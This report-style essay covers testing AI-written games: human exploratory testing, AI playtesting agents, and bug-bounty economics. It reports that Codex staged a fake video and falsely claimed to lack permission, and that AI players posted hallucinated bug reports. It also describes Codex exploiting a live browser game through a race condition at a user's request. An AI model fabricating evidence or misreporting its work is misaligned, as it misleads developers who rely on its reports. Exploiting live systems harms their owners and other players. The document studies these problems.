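A person can also notice that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Some testers saw properties of a model change when they had done nothing to change them. This eases the oracle problem considerably, because people can spot unexpected changes in a huge number of situations that nobody would think to list. An automated check can detect such changes only in values that somebody has chosen in advance. Many of the failures in the study turned up outside the feature the tester had set out to examine.

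Testers then followed up on what they noticed. One typed the longest text that a field would accept, and the end of it appeared in a different window. He had seen similar failures in that program before and used that experience to find more. Another tester saved a model in the old version of a program and opened it in the new one. The company advised customers against switching versions mid-project, but the tester knew that some had to. An exploit hunter similarly pays more attention to what people will do than to what the instructions recommend.

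Suspicion also helps hunters choose which combinations of features to try, since there are often too many to test one by one. A game with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The hunter in the card shop wants to remove a second card, so they can ignore most of these and start with the few features that let the player leave the shop and return, or undo a purchase. A fuzzer with the right rule could try far more combinations, but the hunter can start before anyone has written the rule.

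These testers had advantages that the first tester of an AI-written game would lack. Their managers regarded them as high performers, they averaged more than five years in their field, and their products had been in development for over a decade. Detecting nearly half of the failures depended on knowing the program, and nobody would have years of experience with a game that an agent finished overnight. Its testers would have to rely on their knowledge of similar games and on comparisons within the game. For instance, if the campfire allows only one upgrade, the shop should probably allow only one removal.

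### Exploring compared with following a script

Many testers believe that exploring finds more bugs than following written test cases. Controlled experiments support this when time is short, but much of the difference comes from the time it takes to write the test cases.

The first experiment dates from 2007. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013), written by two of its three researchers, describes it and a repeat. In the first experiment, 79 students tested a text editor that contained both real and seeded bugs. Each student spent one 90-minute session exploring and another, on different features, following test cases they had written beforehand. The students found an average of 7.04 bugs by exploring and 6.37 with test cases. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. But writing the test cases had taken another seven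 hours per student.

In the repeat, 51 students worked without a time limit. This time, testing with the test cases turned up slightly more bugs, 6.06 against 5.47, but again chance could easily explain the difference.

In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) had 46 students and 24 professionals test the same editor. Half explored it and half used test cases, and everyone had 90 minutes in total, including any time spent writing test cases. The explorers found more than four times as many bugs.

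| Experiment | Testers | Hours each, exploring | Hours each, with test cases | Bugs each, exploring | Bugs each, with test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2007 experiment | 79 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 7.04 | 6.37 |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä's repeat | 51 | 4.6 | 19.5 | 5.47 | 6.06 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 70 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.34 | 1.83 |

The hours in the table include writing the test cases. Exploring found far more bugs than written test cases when testers had to prepare within the same 90 minutes, but the two methods found about the same number when testers could prepare in their own time. A model can now draft test cases for AI-written software in minutes, which removes most of the preparation time that made exploring look so efficient. The comparison then depends more on how good the model's test cases are.

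Exploring may still have an advantage with complicated bugs. In Afzal and colleagues' experiment, 35% of the bugs that explorers found appeared only with a combination of at least two inputs or actions, compared with 21% of those found with test cases. The card shop's bug is an example of this kind. Explorers also found 131 bugs in the two most serious categories, while the other group found 16. But people writing test cases in a hurry would tend to stick to simple ones, so some of this difference may also come from the time limit.

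More hours of exploring didn't reliably produce more bugs. In the repeat experiment, the correlation between hours spent and bugs found was 0.03 for explorers, compared with 0.45 for students running their test cases. The students reported their own hours and tested only a small part of the editor, so this is only weak evidence that a lone explorer can run out of ideas. If so, bringing in a new tester may help more than giving the same one more time.

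None of these experiments compared people with automated checks. A person following a written test case can still notice a strange flicker or a wrong total elsewhere on the screen, but an automated version checks only what its author specified. The difference between explorers and automated scripts could therefore be larger than the difference between the two groups of people. The explorers also weren't hunting exploits. In the repeat, they were instructed to take a typical user's point of view.

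### Testers tend to check what should work

Without prompting, people often don't try hard to break a program. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments with testers of varying expertise, who mostly tried the functions in the program's specification. Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, a tendency to look for cases that would confirm an idea and neglect those that would refute it. Greater expertise and a more complete specification reduced the tendency but did not eliminate it.

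The agent's unit test for the card shop was only slightly more demanding, because it tried a second removal immediately after the first. A tester would think to open the map before the second removal only if they already suspected that the limit could fail.

In a follow-up, *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) had testers talk aloud as they worked. They found that the specification drove the testers' ideas about what to test, and concluded that thorough specifications are important for good testing. A list of things that must never happen would presumably help most, but people who ask an agent for a game in three sentences rarely supply one.

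This is the best theoretical argument for exploit hunters. Telling someone to get a second card removal by any means makes trying to break the program the obvious test. These experiments don't show that the instruction works, because they only measured the habit. A hunter could also develop a narrower habit, such as trying the same five tricks on every game.

### Why a second tester helps

Testers differ so much that who does the testing can matter more than which method they use. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (Myers, 1978), 59 experienced professionals looked for errors in a small program using seven methods. The number of errors found varied enormously from person to person, and some methods were better at finding certain types of error. Pairs did best for their cost when the two people tested separately and then pooled their findings.

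Pooling testers' findings helps to the extent that they find different bugs. Suppose each of two testers finds 40% of the bugs. If their findings are independent, the second also catches 40% of the 60% that the first missed, and together they find 64%. If they always find the same bugs, the second adds nothing. Real pairs usually fall between these two cases, because nearly everyone finds the easy bugs.

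In Itkonen and Mäntylä's repeat study, 51 students made about 280 valid reports while exploring, but the reports overlapped so much that they described only 40 distinct bugs. Even so, the group did far better than a typical member. Each student explored only half of the features, so if the 40 bugs were evenly divided between the halves, the average student found a little over a quarter of the bugs that the group found in the same half. The overlap between testers can also be used to estimate how many bugs all of them missed.

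Most makers of small AI-written games probably have just one friend test the game. This is a considerable risk, because if the friend finds nothing, the makers can't tell whether the game is in good shape or the friend is a poor tester.

### What human testers miss

People overlook some visible failures, whereas a fuzzer applies the same checks on every run. Itkonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Victor Basili and Richard Selby in which testers recognised only 70% of the failures they could have observed.

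In *Experiment Report* (Zhang, Xu and Pan, 2025), 276 people looked in game screenshots for bugs such as missing textures and objects passing through walls. They earned 41.3% of the available points when working alone and 62.7% with help from GPT-4o. But when GPT-4o both misdescribed a picture and misjudged the bug, people who saw its answer scored 9.8%, compared with 30.6% for people working alone.

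Some of the pictures contained no bug, but people often reported one anyway. These pictures were scored all or nothing, and people working alone scored 27.3% on the ones where GPT-4o had wrongly seen a bug, so they raised a false alarm nearly three times in four. The pictures that had misled GPT-4o were unusually confusing, often because the game had an exaggerated visual style. Participants also spent only about nine seconds on each picture and never played the games, so the figures are a poor guide to how professional testers perform. They do show that many players can't easily tell a bug from an artistic choice.

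The students in the text-editor experiment had a similar problem. About 23% of the reports they wrote while exploring were invalid because they repeated an earlier report, described a bug that didn't exist or made no sense. With test cases, the figure was about 28%. Somebody has to read all of these reports, and paying testers for each one can quickly increase the number. Designers also have to settle disagreements, because one player may report an unbeatable card combination as a bug while another thinks finding it is the point of the game.

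Human testing is uneven too. People get tired and return to familiar paths, and a game makes this worse because each attempt starts at the beginning. If a full run takes two hours and three of every four attempts fail after an hour, the first half of the game is tested four times as often as the second. This is a good reason to give testers cheats, as METR's researcher did, or saved games from later stages. Doing so makes the testing somewhat less realistic, because a tester who jumps to the last boss may have a deck that no player would have at that point.

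According to Itkonen and Mäntylä, an earlier study of three companies found that the main shortcomings of exploratory testing were difficulty tracking what testers had covered, heavy reliance on the individual tester and, in some cases, difficulty repeating a test. A fuzzer can save its button presses, while a playtester may remember only that the shop did something odd after a long fight. Game developers can avoid much of this trouble by recording every click.

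The most serious limitation is that people can't retest everything after each change. At Spawn, the online world where agents release new code every hour, a two-hour playthrough would be out of date before it ended. An exploit hunter's discovery can stay useful for longer if someone turns it into an automated test, which the model did well in Vathana and colleagues' experiment.

### The missing comparison

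No known experiment has compared how many bugs exploit hunters and a strong set of automated checks find in the same AI-written program. Wunderlich and colleagues come closest, but their automated checks were ordinary unit tests and their players weren't trying to exploit anything. A good fuzzer with the right rules might also have found most of the bugs that people found in the other studies. Without a direct comparison, it is hard to say how many it would have missed.

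An older experiment gives some reason to expect human testers and automated checks to complement each other. *Tester Interactivity makes a Difference in Search-Based Software Testing* (2015) compared manual exploratory testing with a tool that searches automatically for useful tests while a person guides it. The tool and the manual testers produced different test cases, and the person's guidance significantly affected what the tool found. But two different tests can expose the same bug, and the software was not written by AI.

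## Can AI agents do the exploit hunting instead?

AI agents can already do part of an exploit hunter's job. In two 2026 tests with known bugs, the best agents found 48% and 65% of them. In a live browser game, another agent reached first place by getting around the rules. But none of these agents competed against human exploit hunters, and agents sometimes report bugs that don't exist.

### How a playtesting agent works

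A playtesting agent is a language model that can read what a running game is doing and choose the next move. Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *GBQA*, describe a design that works in a loop. In the faulty card shop, where opening the map allows a second card removal, one pass might go like this:

1. Observe. The agent reads that the shop is open, the deck has nine cards and the removal button is off.
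2. Predict. From the rules, or from similar games, it works out that opening and closing the map should leave the button off.
3. Act. It opens the map and closes it.
4. Compare. The button is now on, which doesn't match the prediction.
5. Reproduce. It starts a new game and repeats the steps. It may also try them without the map, to see whether the map matters.
6. Report. It writes down what it expected, what happened and the shortest list of steps that causes it.

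Jiang and colleagues' agent gives each suspected bug a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold. A long session produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent keeps the latest moves in full and summarises earlier ones. When it restarts the game, it begins with notes on what it has and hasn't explored. Without memory, it often retested the same situations.

The agent judges the game's behavior against its own prediction, so a wrong prediction can hide a bug. For example, an agent that wrongly thinks opening the map ends a visit would expect the button to come back on, so it wouldn't report the bug. This mistake is more likely if the same model wrote the game.

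When an agent that plays from the screen clicks on a card and nothing happens, the card may be broken or the click may have missed. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists telling these apart among the things such an agent has to do. Many set-ups avoid the problem by letting the agent send commands such as "remove card 3" and read the result as text. This takes less compute, but it can bypass the faulty code. If the agent's commands don't run the code behind the button that closes the map, the agent will never trigger the shop bug.

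### Half the known bugs in 30 AI-built games

For the GBQA benchmark, AI agents organised like a game studio wrote 30 small web games. One of them, Castle, is a text adventure in which the player needs three fragments of a key to leave a haunted manor. Of its three listed bugs, only the one that lets the player assemble the key from any two fragments is a clear exploit. The other two are that the bedroom's description reveals a hidden key before the player opens the drawer, and that dropped objects don't appear in the room's description.

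Jiang and colleagues told the testing agents to expose bugs and broken rules rather than finish quickly, which is close to an exploit hunter's aim. Each model tested the games in two ways. As a player, it could use only the game. In quality-assurance mode, it also had the design documents and source code. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did best:

| Moves allowed per game | Bugs found as a player | Bugs found with documents and source code |
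|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.94% | 25.00% |
| 100 | 23.39% | 34.68% |
| 200 | 29.03% | 41.13% |
| 500 | 35.48% | 48.39% |

The agent found 60 of the benchmark's 124 bugs (48.39%). It found 31 with a budget of 50 moves, while raising the budget from 200 to 500 moves added only nine. It found most of the easy bugs within 300 moves but was still finding hard ones near move 500. Finding hard bugs requires keeping track of events over a long stretch of play, so a short test is especially likely to miss them.

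Reasoning before answering helped more than model size did. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen3 found 33.87% with reasoning, while a version seven times as large found 18.55% without it.

The 48% probably overstates the share of the games' bugs that the best agent found. The answer key began as reports from an agent that tested each game during construction, although Jiang and colleagues describe the bugs as injected. If that agent found too few, the system made the game more complicated. Three professional testers then checked 378 candidate bugs and confirmed 124. Bugs that no agent noticed during construction never entered the key. If the games contained 124 unlisted bugs and the best agent found none of them, its 60 would be 24% of the total.

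The study also reports only recall, the share of known bugs found. An agent can raise its recall by reporting everything that looks odd, and the results don't include how many false reports came with the 60 real ones. The testers rejected two thirds of the candidates, which suggests that the number could be large.

### Planted bugs in an unreleased game

A test at Riot Games, the company behind *League of Legends*, does measure false reports. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes Buddy, an agent that combines ordinary language models with existing agent software. Buddy plays Dogwood, an unpublished 3D role-playing game, so the models can't have learned the solution from a walkthrough.

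The bug-finding test, BugGym, has 48 scenarios of one or more quests. Each scenario comes in a clean version and a version with one planted bug, which makes 96 trials per model. Thirty-seven of the planted bugs break something, for example by putting a necessary item out of reach. The other 11 are design problems, such as a quest log that gives away a twist. The agents couldn't see the source code.

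| Model | Planted bugs found, of 48 | Reports | Precision | Unplanned bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 (43.8%) | 36 | 91.7% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 (54.2%) | 74 | 95.9% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 (64.6%) | 67 | 98.5% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 (64.6%) | 56 | 89.3% | 10 |

Precision is the share of reports that describe a real bug, planted or not. Astra had no false reports and one that remained undecided. The same unplanned bug could count again in each new trial, so Astra's 66 accepted reports describe 42 different bugs. Astra and Argon's lead may be partly due to having 45 minutes per trial, while the other two had 30.

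The AI judge that decided which reports were right was GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the four models under test. It read each report alongside the list of planted bugs, the source code and a record of the play. If a report matched no planted bug, the judge looked for evidence that the problem was real anyway, but it did not replay the game. Access to the code helps a lot because the judge can check whether a faulty rule exists, but it could still accept a plausible account of something that never happens in play. Maniar and Banatt give no figure for how often people agreed with the judge. Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between their own judge and people, though that judge had the easier job of matching reports to a list.

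Maniar and Banatt told the agents in BugGym to complete quests and report problems on the way, so it isn't quite a test of exploit hunting. Some of its bugs appear only if a player does something unhelpful, such as destroying an item needed for the quest, and an agent trying to finish has little reason to do that. An agent told to break the quest might have found more of these bugs, or it might have wandered away from the quest and missed others.

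A developer can change how Buddy plays by giving it a short description of its character. One version won Dogwood through heroic conquest, while another avoided unnecessary fights and ended the game through diplomacy. Maniar and Banatt don't report whether changing the character helped Buddy find more bugs.

GBQA's 48% in April and BugGym's 65% in November don't form a trend, because the two tests used different games, bugs, instructions and models, and let the agents see different things. Measuring progress would require running old and new models on the same test.

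### A comparison with three human testers

Neither GBQA nor BugGym includes a human baseline, but *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does. It compares three professional testers with TITAN, an agent based on GPT-4o, on the same 20 tasks in two commercial online role-playing games. The bugs came from problems the developers had already logged, and neither the testers nor TITAN knew where they were.

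TITAN found 15 bugs, while the testers found five according to one of the paper's tables and three according to another. The testers completed every task and TITAN completed 95%, but the testers' state coverage averaged 27% in one game and 41% in the other, compared with 72% and 74% for TITAN. The testers took about 21 hours in total, compared with 13 for TITAN.

TITAN found four previously unknown bugs. In one, a quest to defeat six enemies sometimes ended after five. TITAN found it by leaving the fight to gather a resource, while the testers followed the instructions and missed it. This fits Teasley and colleagues' observation that people mostly test what is supposed to work.

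The result is weak evidence about human exploit hunters, because the testers were new to both games and their job was to complete the tasks. About 30% of TITAN's alarms were false. GPT-4o is several generations old, so a current agent would probably do better in the comparison and raise fewer false alarms. A fair comparison would also need testers who were trying to break the games.

### An agent that cheated its way to first place

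EggGame, a small browser game by Liad Ben Moshe, better shows what an agent does when it is trying to win. Players tap an egg, hatch a bird, fight other players' birds for coins and spend the coins on upgrades. In *How Many Exploits Does It Take to Turn an Egg*, shmulc describes asking Codex for a stronger bird, then for first place, then for every upgrade. shmulc also told Codex, wrongly, that the game was a capture-the-flag contest, a security competition where the aim is to break in. The post doesn't say whether AI wrote the game's code.

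The strongest bird hatches after 33,000 taps. The browser counted taps and sent them to the server in batches. The server rejected a jump straight to 33,000 but accepted batches of about 50 without checking that anyone had tapped, so Codex kept sending those.

The upgrades needed a cleverer trick. The last levels cost 83,207 coins each, and beating the second-placed player paid 136. With 83,214 coins in the account, Codex started an upgrade, waited about a quarter of a second and started a fight:

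- Both operations read a balance of 83,214.
- The upgrade finished first, stored the stronger bird and wrote a balance of 7.
- The slower fight added 136 to the balance it had read earlier and wrote 83,350.

The player kept the upgrade and got the money back. This is a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which operations finish. Upgrades and fights each worked correctly on their own, so separate tests of them would have passed.

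The game's checks had stopped the simpler tricks. The server rejected strange upgrade quantities, blocked direct changes to the database and ignored a false claim to be an administrator. When Codex started many fights at once, nearly all returned a victory, but the account received only one reward. That failed attempt showed that one operation could overwrite another's result, which suggested the later trick.

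The most serious flaw was that the server let anyone read all 17 players' full records, including their device identifiers, when the ranking page needed only names and scores. This gave players no advantage in the game, so a hunter who cares only about winning might not bother to report it.

This is exploit hunting in the full sense, and Codex kept at it long enough to win 91 times in a row to pay for the last four levels. But it is one success on a small game, and the account doesn't clearly separate Codex's ideas from shmulc's. A person set the goal and kept raising it. shmulc told Ben Moshe about the flaws only afterwards. A developer who wants this kind of test would do better to run it on a private copy.

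### AI players in an AI-written game

SpaceMolt is an online space game whose players are AI agents. According to SpaceMolt's *Welcome to AI Tech Debt*, written 86 days after the game's launch in January 2026, its server had 219,834 lines of Go code. Claude wrote almost all of the code, reviewed it, and wrote the tests. People had read almost none of it.

The project ran each change through static analysis, unit tests and tests of the whole system with a real database. One Claude reviewer looked for risky changes, and another checked that new commands worked everywhere they should. People approved changes at three points, usually after reading a summary.

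In April a SpaceMolt player sent 2,300 distress calls in a short time. Each call created about 25 rescue missions for other players. More than 50,000 missions piled up, and the server ran out of memory. Restarting didn't help because the server loaded the abandoned missions again. The repair included a one-hour wait between calls and automatic removal of old missions. The command had worked as described, but nobody had asked for a limit. The shops in the two AI-written card games that METR's researcher played had the same kind of gap.

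A different fault had overloaded the database the day before. The server saved every player's playing time about once a minute, which was harmless with ten players but caused bursts of over 200 simultaneous writes with more than a thousand. The fix changed one value from true to false. No test had simulated that many players, and the line looked harmless to anyone reading the code.

In both cases, players exposed the fault just through heavy use. SpaceMolt doesn't say whether the distress caller meant to cause trouble. Its developers also looked for faults themselves, and SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026) reports that a security audit on the fourth day led to fixes for 28 critical problems.

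AI players are less dependable as reporters. cahaseler, who works on the game, keeps two of them running: a faction with several accounts that trades and crafts, and a lone pilot that fights, explores and runs missions (*Behind the Scenes*, 2026). When something breaks, he asks for a structured report and pastes it into a coding session, and a fix can be live within an hour. But he describes the bug reports that AI players post on the game's forum as "frequently hallucinated or based on misunderstandings". When a bug froze the server 17 minutes after every restart, the AI players started treating the outages as part of the story. An AI community manager answers the forum posts, and cahaseler reads each reply before it is posted, partly to avoid confirming bugs that don't exist.

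The developers wrote the April account with Claude Code and had other Claude agents check it against the project's records. The account is unusually frank about failures, but it can only list faults that somebody noticed.

Heavily tested software has similar gaps. The database company ClickHouse runs tests tens of millions of times a day, and both people and an AI reviewer check each code change. It reports that some defects still get through, and that new code often contains lines its tests never reach. Its testing agent, ClickGap, has submitted roughly 200 changes to cover such lines.

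### Filtering out false reports

False reports take time because somebody has to investigate each one. Some also include false evidence, like the staged video that Luu got from Codex in mid-2025. Before making the video, Codex had attributed the bug to several code changes that couldn't have caused it. It had also said that it lacked permission to record the real test environment, which Luu says was untrue. A developer who trusted the video would have tried to fix the wrong thing.

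In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes several remedies, the most direct of which is to have separate agents try to reproduce each bug. Suppose a check passes 90% of real bugs and 10% of false reports. Applied to GBQA's 378 candidates, it would keep about 112 of the 124 real bugs and 25 of the 254 rejected reports, raising precision from 33% to 81%. A second, equally good and fully independent check would raise precision to about 98% but leave only about 100 real bugs. These rates are invented, and real checks are rarely independent, as the false alarms that survived *VSpector*'s audit showed.

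Varying the reviewers' roles makes their mistakes less alike. Luu gives agents different personas, including "contrarian" ones, and found that this removed more false reports for the same money than asking the same question repeatedly.

Requiring a video or similar record also helps. Luu found that this reduced false reports somewhat, and that having agents review the record reduced them further. Review works best when one agent watches the video and another reads the code that produced it. An agent reading the code might have noticed the artificial browser in Codex's fake. When an agent files a report in BugGym, the system adds the player's position, the state of the quest and the latest screenshot from the game itself, so the agent can't make them up.

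Luu gives no error rates for any of these methods, but had no known false reports while using a model that was probably weaker than Anthropic's Mythos. Dennis Snell, a programmer, told Luu about spending a day on security reports from Mythos, many of them worthless. Bounty programmes also receive worthless AI reports. A better model may not solve this problem if nobody checks its reports before sending them.

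A reported behaviour can be reproducible without being a bug. GBQA instructed the human testers to reject reproducible behaviour if it was consistent with the design.

### What agents do cheaply and what still needs a person

Agents save the most on repeated tests. Buddy finished Dogwood's main quest for a median of $0.69 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $13.60 with GPT-6 Astra, although in those runs the player couldn't die and won every fight instantly. A coding agent then turned a successful run into a script, which finishes the game in 7.6 minutes without a language model and which a developer could run after every change. The script is a good way to check that quests still work, but it is poor at finding new exploits because it repeats one known route.

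Agents can also read the code while they play, which many playtesters can't do. In GBQA, access to the documents and source code raised the best agent's total from 44 bugs to 60. Agents can also find a lot by reading alone. Takahashi (2026), in *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*, reports that Claude Fable 5 found security flaws in Fiedler's ten-year-old network libraries, which he had thought were completely secure.

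People still have to decide what the rules should be, which faults matter and whether a game is fun. In April, SpaceMolt's repair bot handled 51 bug-report threads and shipped fixes for 33 of them. By the time of SpaceMolt's *Dispatches from the Void*, the server had grown to around 480,000 lines that nobody on the team had read, but the developers still didn't let the bot merge its own fixes, partly because they worried that a player might exploit the bot.

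For a small AI-written game, it makes sense to run agents first. They should have the source code, the designer's notes and explicit instructions to cheat, and other agents should check their reports. A person can then spend an hour or two testing where the rules are unclear and trying the parts of the game that the agents' commands bypass, such as the button that closes the map.

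## How do pay and competition change what testers look for and report?

How developers pay exploit hunters affects which bugs the hunters look for and which ones they report. Every common payment scheme rewards something useful, but testers can game all of them.

| Scheme | What it rewards | How a tester can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Time spent, including time on hunches that fail | Working slowly or repeating safe routes |
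| A fixed sum per bug | Many easy finds | Reporting trivia, or splitting one bug into several |
| A sum that depends on severity | Serious finds | Exaggerating the damage |
| Payment to the first finder only | Speed, and looking where rivals don't | Sending half-checked reports, or getting tips from the developer's staff |
| One prize for the best exploit | A single impressive find | Withholding smaller bugs, or arranging for a planted one |

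Hourly pay helps with exploit hunting because a tester can spend three hours on a suspicion that comes to nothing and still earn the usual amount. The developer takes on the risk of paying for fruitless searches, and can't easily tell whether a tester who found nothing searched hard or barely searched.

If testers earn a fixed $50 for each bug, a misspelled card name pays as much as an exploit that lets a player remove a second card at the shop. If opening the map or the deck list turns the shop's removal button back on, a tester can file two reports and collect $100, even if one faulty line causes both. Paying once per cause removes the gain from reporting both, but then someone has to trace every report to the code. A developer who has never read the code would have to leave that to an agent.

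Paying testers according to a bug's severity leads to arguments over the rating. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg (2024), the lead developer of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet with billions of installations, writes that the security team sometimes sets a severity against the reporter's will.

Paying only the first person to report a bug keeps the developer from paying for the same bug more than once. But testers then have little reason to report duplicates, which the developer could have used to estimate how many bugs remain. The rule also makes inside information valuable. Someone on the developer's side can tell a friend about a bug the team has already found, or plant one with a one-sentence instruction to a coding agent, and share the reward.

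A single large prize encourages ambitious attempts, but a tester who has found only a small bug gains nothing by reporting it before the deadline and may not bother to report it after losing. A modest payment for each valid bug that doesn't win the prize would fix most of this problem.

### When a deep bug is worth looking for

Suppose a tester earns $50 a bug and finds 1.5 shallow bugs an hour, which comes to $75 an hour. A deep bug that takes ten hours to find is then worth looking for only if it pays more than $750. If rivals report half of the shallow bugs first, the tester earns only $37.50 an hour from them, and the threshold falls to $375. Competition for shallow bugs therefore makes deep ones more attractive, but only by reducing what testers earn from the shallow ones.

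This assumes that the tester is sure to find the deep bug and to report it first. More generally,

minimum reward = hours × hourly earnings elsewhere ÷ (chance of finding the bug × chance of reporting it first)

If the tester has a 50% chance of finding the bug and an 80% chance of being first, the threshold is 10 × $37.50 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8), or about $940. "Elsewhere" also includes other jobs, so if the tester could earn $60 an hour at one, crowding can't push the threshold for a certain find below $600, because the tester would leave first.

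AI agents can take the place of rival testers. If agents report the shallow bugs before any person starts, a tester who is paid per bug has little left to find except the deep ones. This is a good reason to run agents first, but only if finding a deep bug pays more than the tester could earn from other work.

The developer also has to decide whether a deep bug is worth that much. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the reward programmes for the Chromium and Firefox browsers, argues that a report's value depends partly on the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own experts fixed it. For a game, an exploit that thousands of players will stumble on in the first week may be worth more to fix than one that takes an expert ten hours to find. A developer who pays by difficulty alone could spend most of the budget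 on bugs that nobody would have run into.

### Letting the reward rise until someone claims it

Any fixed reward is a guess, because nobody knows in advance how long a program's remaining bugs will take to find. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed starting with a low reward and raising it until somebody claims it. The claimed reward then measures what Schechter calls the cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw.

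Suppose the easiest remaining exploit would cost Alice $120 of her time to find and would cost Bob $200. Alice would like to wait for the reward to grow, but once it passes $200, Bob has a reason to find the exploit and claim the reward first. She will probably report it when the reward is between $120 and $200, so the developer doesn't overpay by much and learns roughly how hard the exploit was to find.

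Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, describes an imaginary case in which the reward starts at $100 and, in his calculations, rises by a dollar an hour. A security flaw earns the full reward and a minor fault earns a tenth of it. After ten hours, a tester reports a minor fault and receives $11, a tenth of the $110 reward, which then drops back to $100. The reward keeps rising and resetting for two months, until fourteen days pass without a report and it reaches $100 + 14 × 24 = $436. The company can then argue that breaking its program costs at least about $436.

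An unclaimed fixed reward of $436 would support the same argument, but the company would have paid $436 for every easy flaw found before then. Forty easy flaws would cost $17,440, compared with $4,400 if testers claimed each one when the rising reward reached about $110. The reset also makes splitting a bug less profitable, since the second half earns only the starting reward. Schechter's *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002) extends the idea from security flaws to defects in general.

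An unclaimed reward is useful evidence of a program's safety only if testers are competing for it. Three friends testing a small game can agree to wait before claiming it. An unclaimed reward also means little if few capable people knew about it, and the evidence goes out of date when tools improve. A reward that nobody claimed in 2024 is poor evidence about a program's safety in late 2026, because an agent may now find in an hour what used to take a specialist a week.

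### What established bounty programmes bought

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that over three years Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, while Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox. Softpedia's *Bug Bounty Programs Are More Cost Effective than Hiring Full Time Researchers* explains that Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, while Google varied the amount with the bug. Google's average was roughly $1,160, so it paid for 2.6 times as many bugs with almost the same money.

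Varying the reward looks like the better policy for a developer who wants many reports, but the comparison is imperfect. Firefox had far more flaws of the highest severity, so Mozilla may have got more for each payment. The researchers attributed the extra flaws to a difference in the browsers' architecture.

Both programmes were cheap compared with salaries. According to the trade site Network Computing, Chrome's rewards averaged $485 a day and Firefox's $658, while one browser-security developer cost about $500 a day including overheads. The researchers estimated that rewards were between 2 and 100 times as cost-effective as hiring people to find the same bugs. But the daily figures leave out the cost of staff to read the reports, which became the main expense once AI let people write reports with almost no effort.

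There is better evidence that higher rewards attract better reports. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top rewards in one of its bug bounty programmes, after about a decade with little change. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examined 957 vulnerabilities that 487 people reported to that programme in 2023 and 2024. After the increase, the programme received more high-value bugs, partly because experienced hunters turned to more valuable targets and partly because skilled newcomers joined. The researchers also had data from two Google programmes whose rewards hadn't changed. However, Google opened a separate programme for its cloud products three months after the increase, so the exact effect is hard to isolate.

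Paying for bugs doesn't stop discoveries from slowing as a bounty programme ages. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. Most had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch. The rate then fell in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so a typical programme received bugs at about 40% of the earlier rate when it was ten times as old.

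The same researchers calculated how a hunter's expected payoff changes with k, the number of bugs the hunter has found in one programme. Rewards rose in proportion to k^1.40, but the chance of finding that many bugs fell faster, in proportion to k^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff proportional to k^−0.45, so the payoff for the tenth bug is only about 35% of that for the first. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rose slightly, in proportion to k^0.19, so a hunter who wants to earn more should switch programmes rather than stay with one.

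Hunters moved between programmes. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. An earlier analysis that Trail of Bits reviews in *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) found that the most productive 1% of hunters sold bugs to nearly five programmes on average. They also reported the most critical bugs, so a programme loses a great deal if it bores them.

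Maillart and colleagues recommend that developers recruit new hunters rather than try to keep those who have already done well, and that they draw attention to major updates, when there are fresh bugs to find. Doubling the number of hunters was associated with 2.14 times as many bugs, though this may be partly because buggy programs attract more hunters. The researchers also had no data on the hours hunters spent, so they can't tell whether hunters left because the bugs had become hard or because something newer had come along.

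### When a player keeps an exploit secret

A player who finds an exploit can use it, sell it or report it. Suppose an exploit in an online game earns the player $40 of tradeable items a week, and each week there is a 10% chance that somebody else reports it. The developer offers $200 to the first person who reports it. Waiting one more week earns the player $40 but carries a 10% chance of losing the $200, an expected loss of $20, so the player keeps quiet.

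In general, it pays to report when

reward > weekly gain from using the exploit ÷ weekly chance that somebody else reports it

The threshold here is $40 ÷ 0.1 = $400. If more hunters join and the weekly chance rises to 50%, the threshold falls to $80 and the player should report at once. Recruiting more hunters can therefore get hidden exploits reported for less money than raising the reward. A credible threat to ban cheaters also helps, because it lowers the gain from using the exploit.

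Before release, an exploit in a single-player game is worth almost nothing to the tester, so there is little reason to hoard it. In a competitive game, though, a tester could save an exploit for launch day, when winning brings prizes or items worth money. In the browser game EggGame, shmulc used Codex's exploits to reach first place and told the developer afterwards. Little was at stake, but a player with more to gain would also use the exploits before reporting them.

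Security flaws can sell for far more than any game trick. Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (2007) reports that Charlie Miller, formerly of the US National Security Agency, said a government agency he wouldn't name had paid him $50,000. In the theoretical model of bounties in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a hunter may make money from a flaw in other ways, such as attacking the system, if the reward isn't attractive enough.

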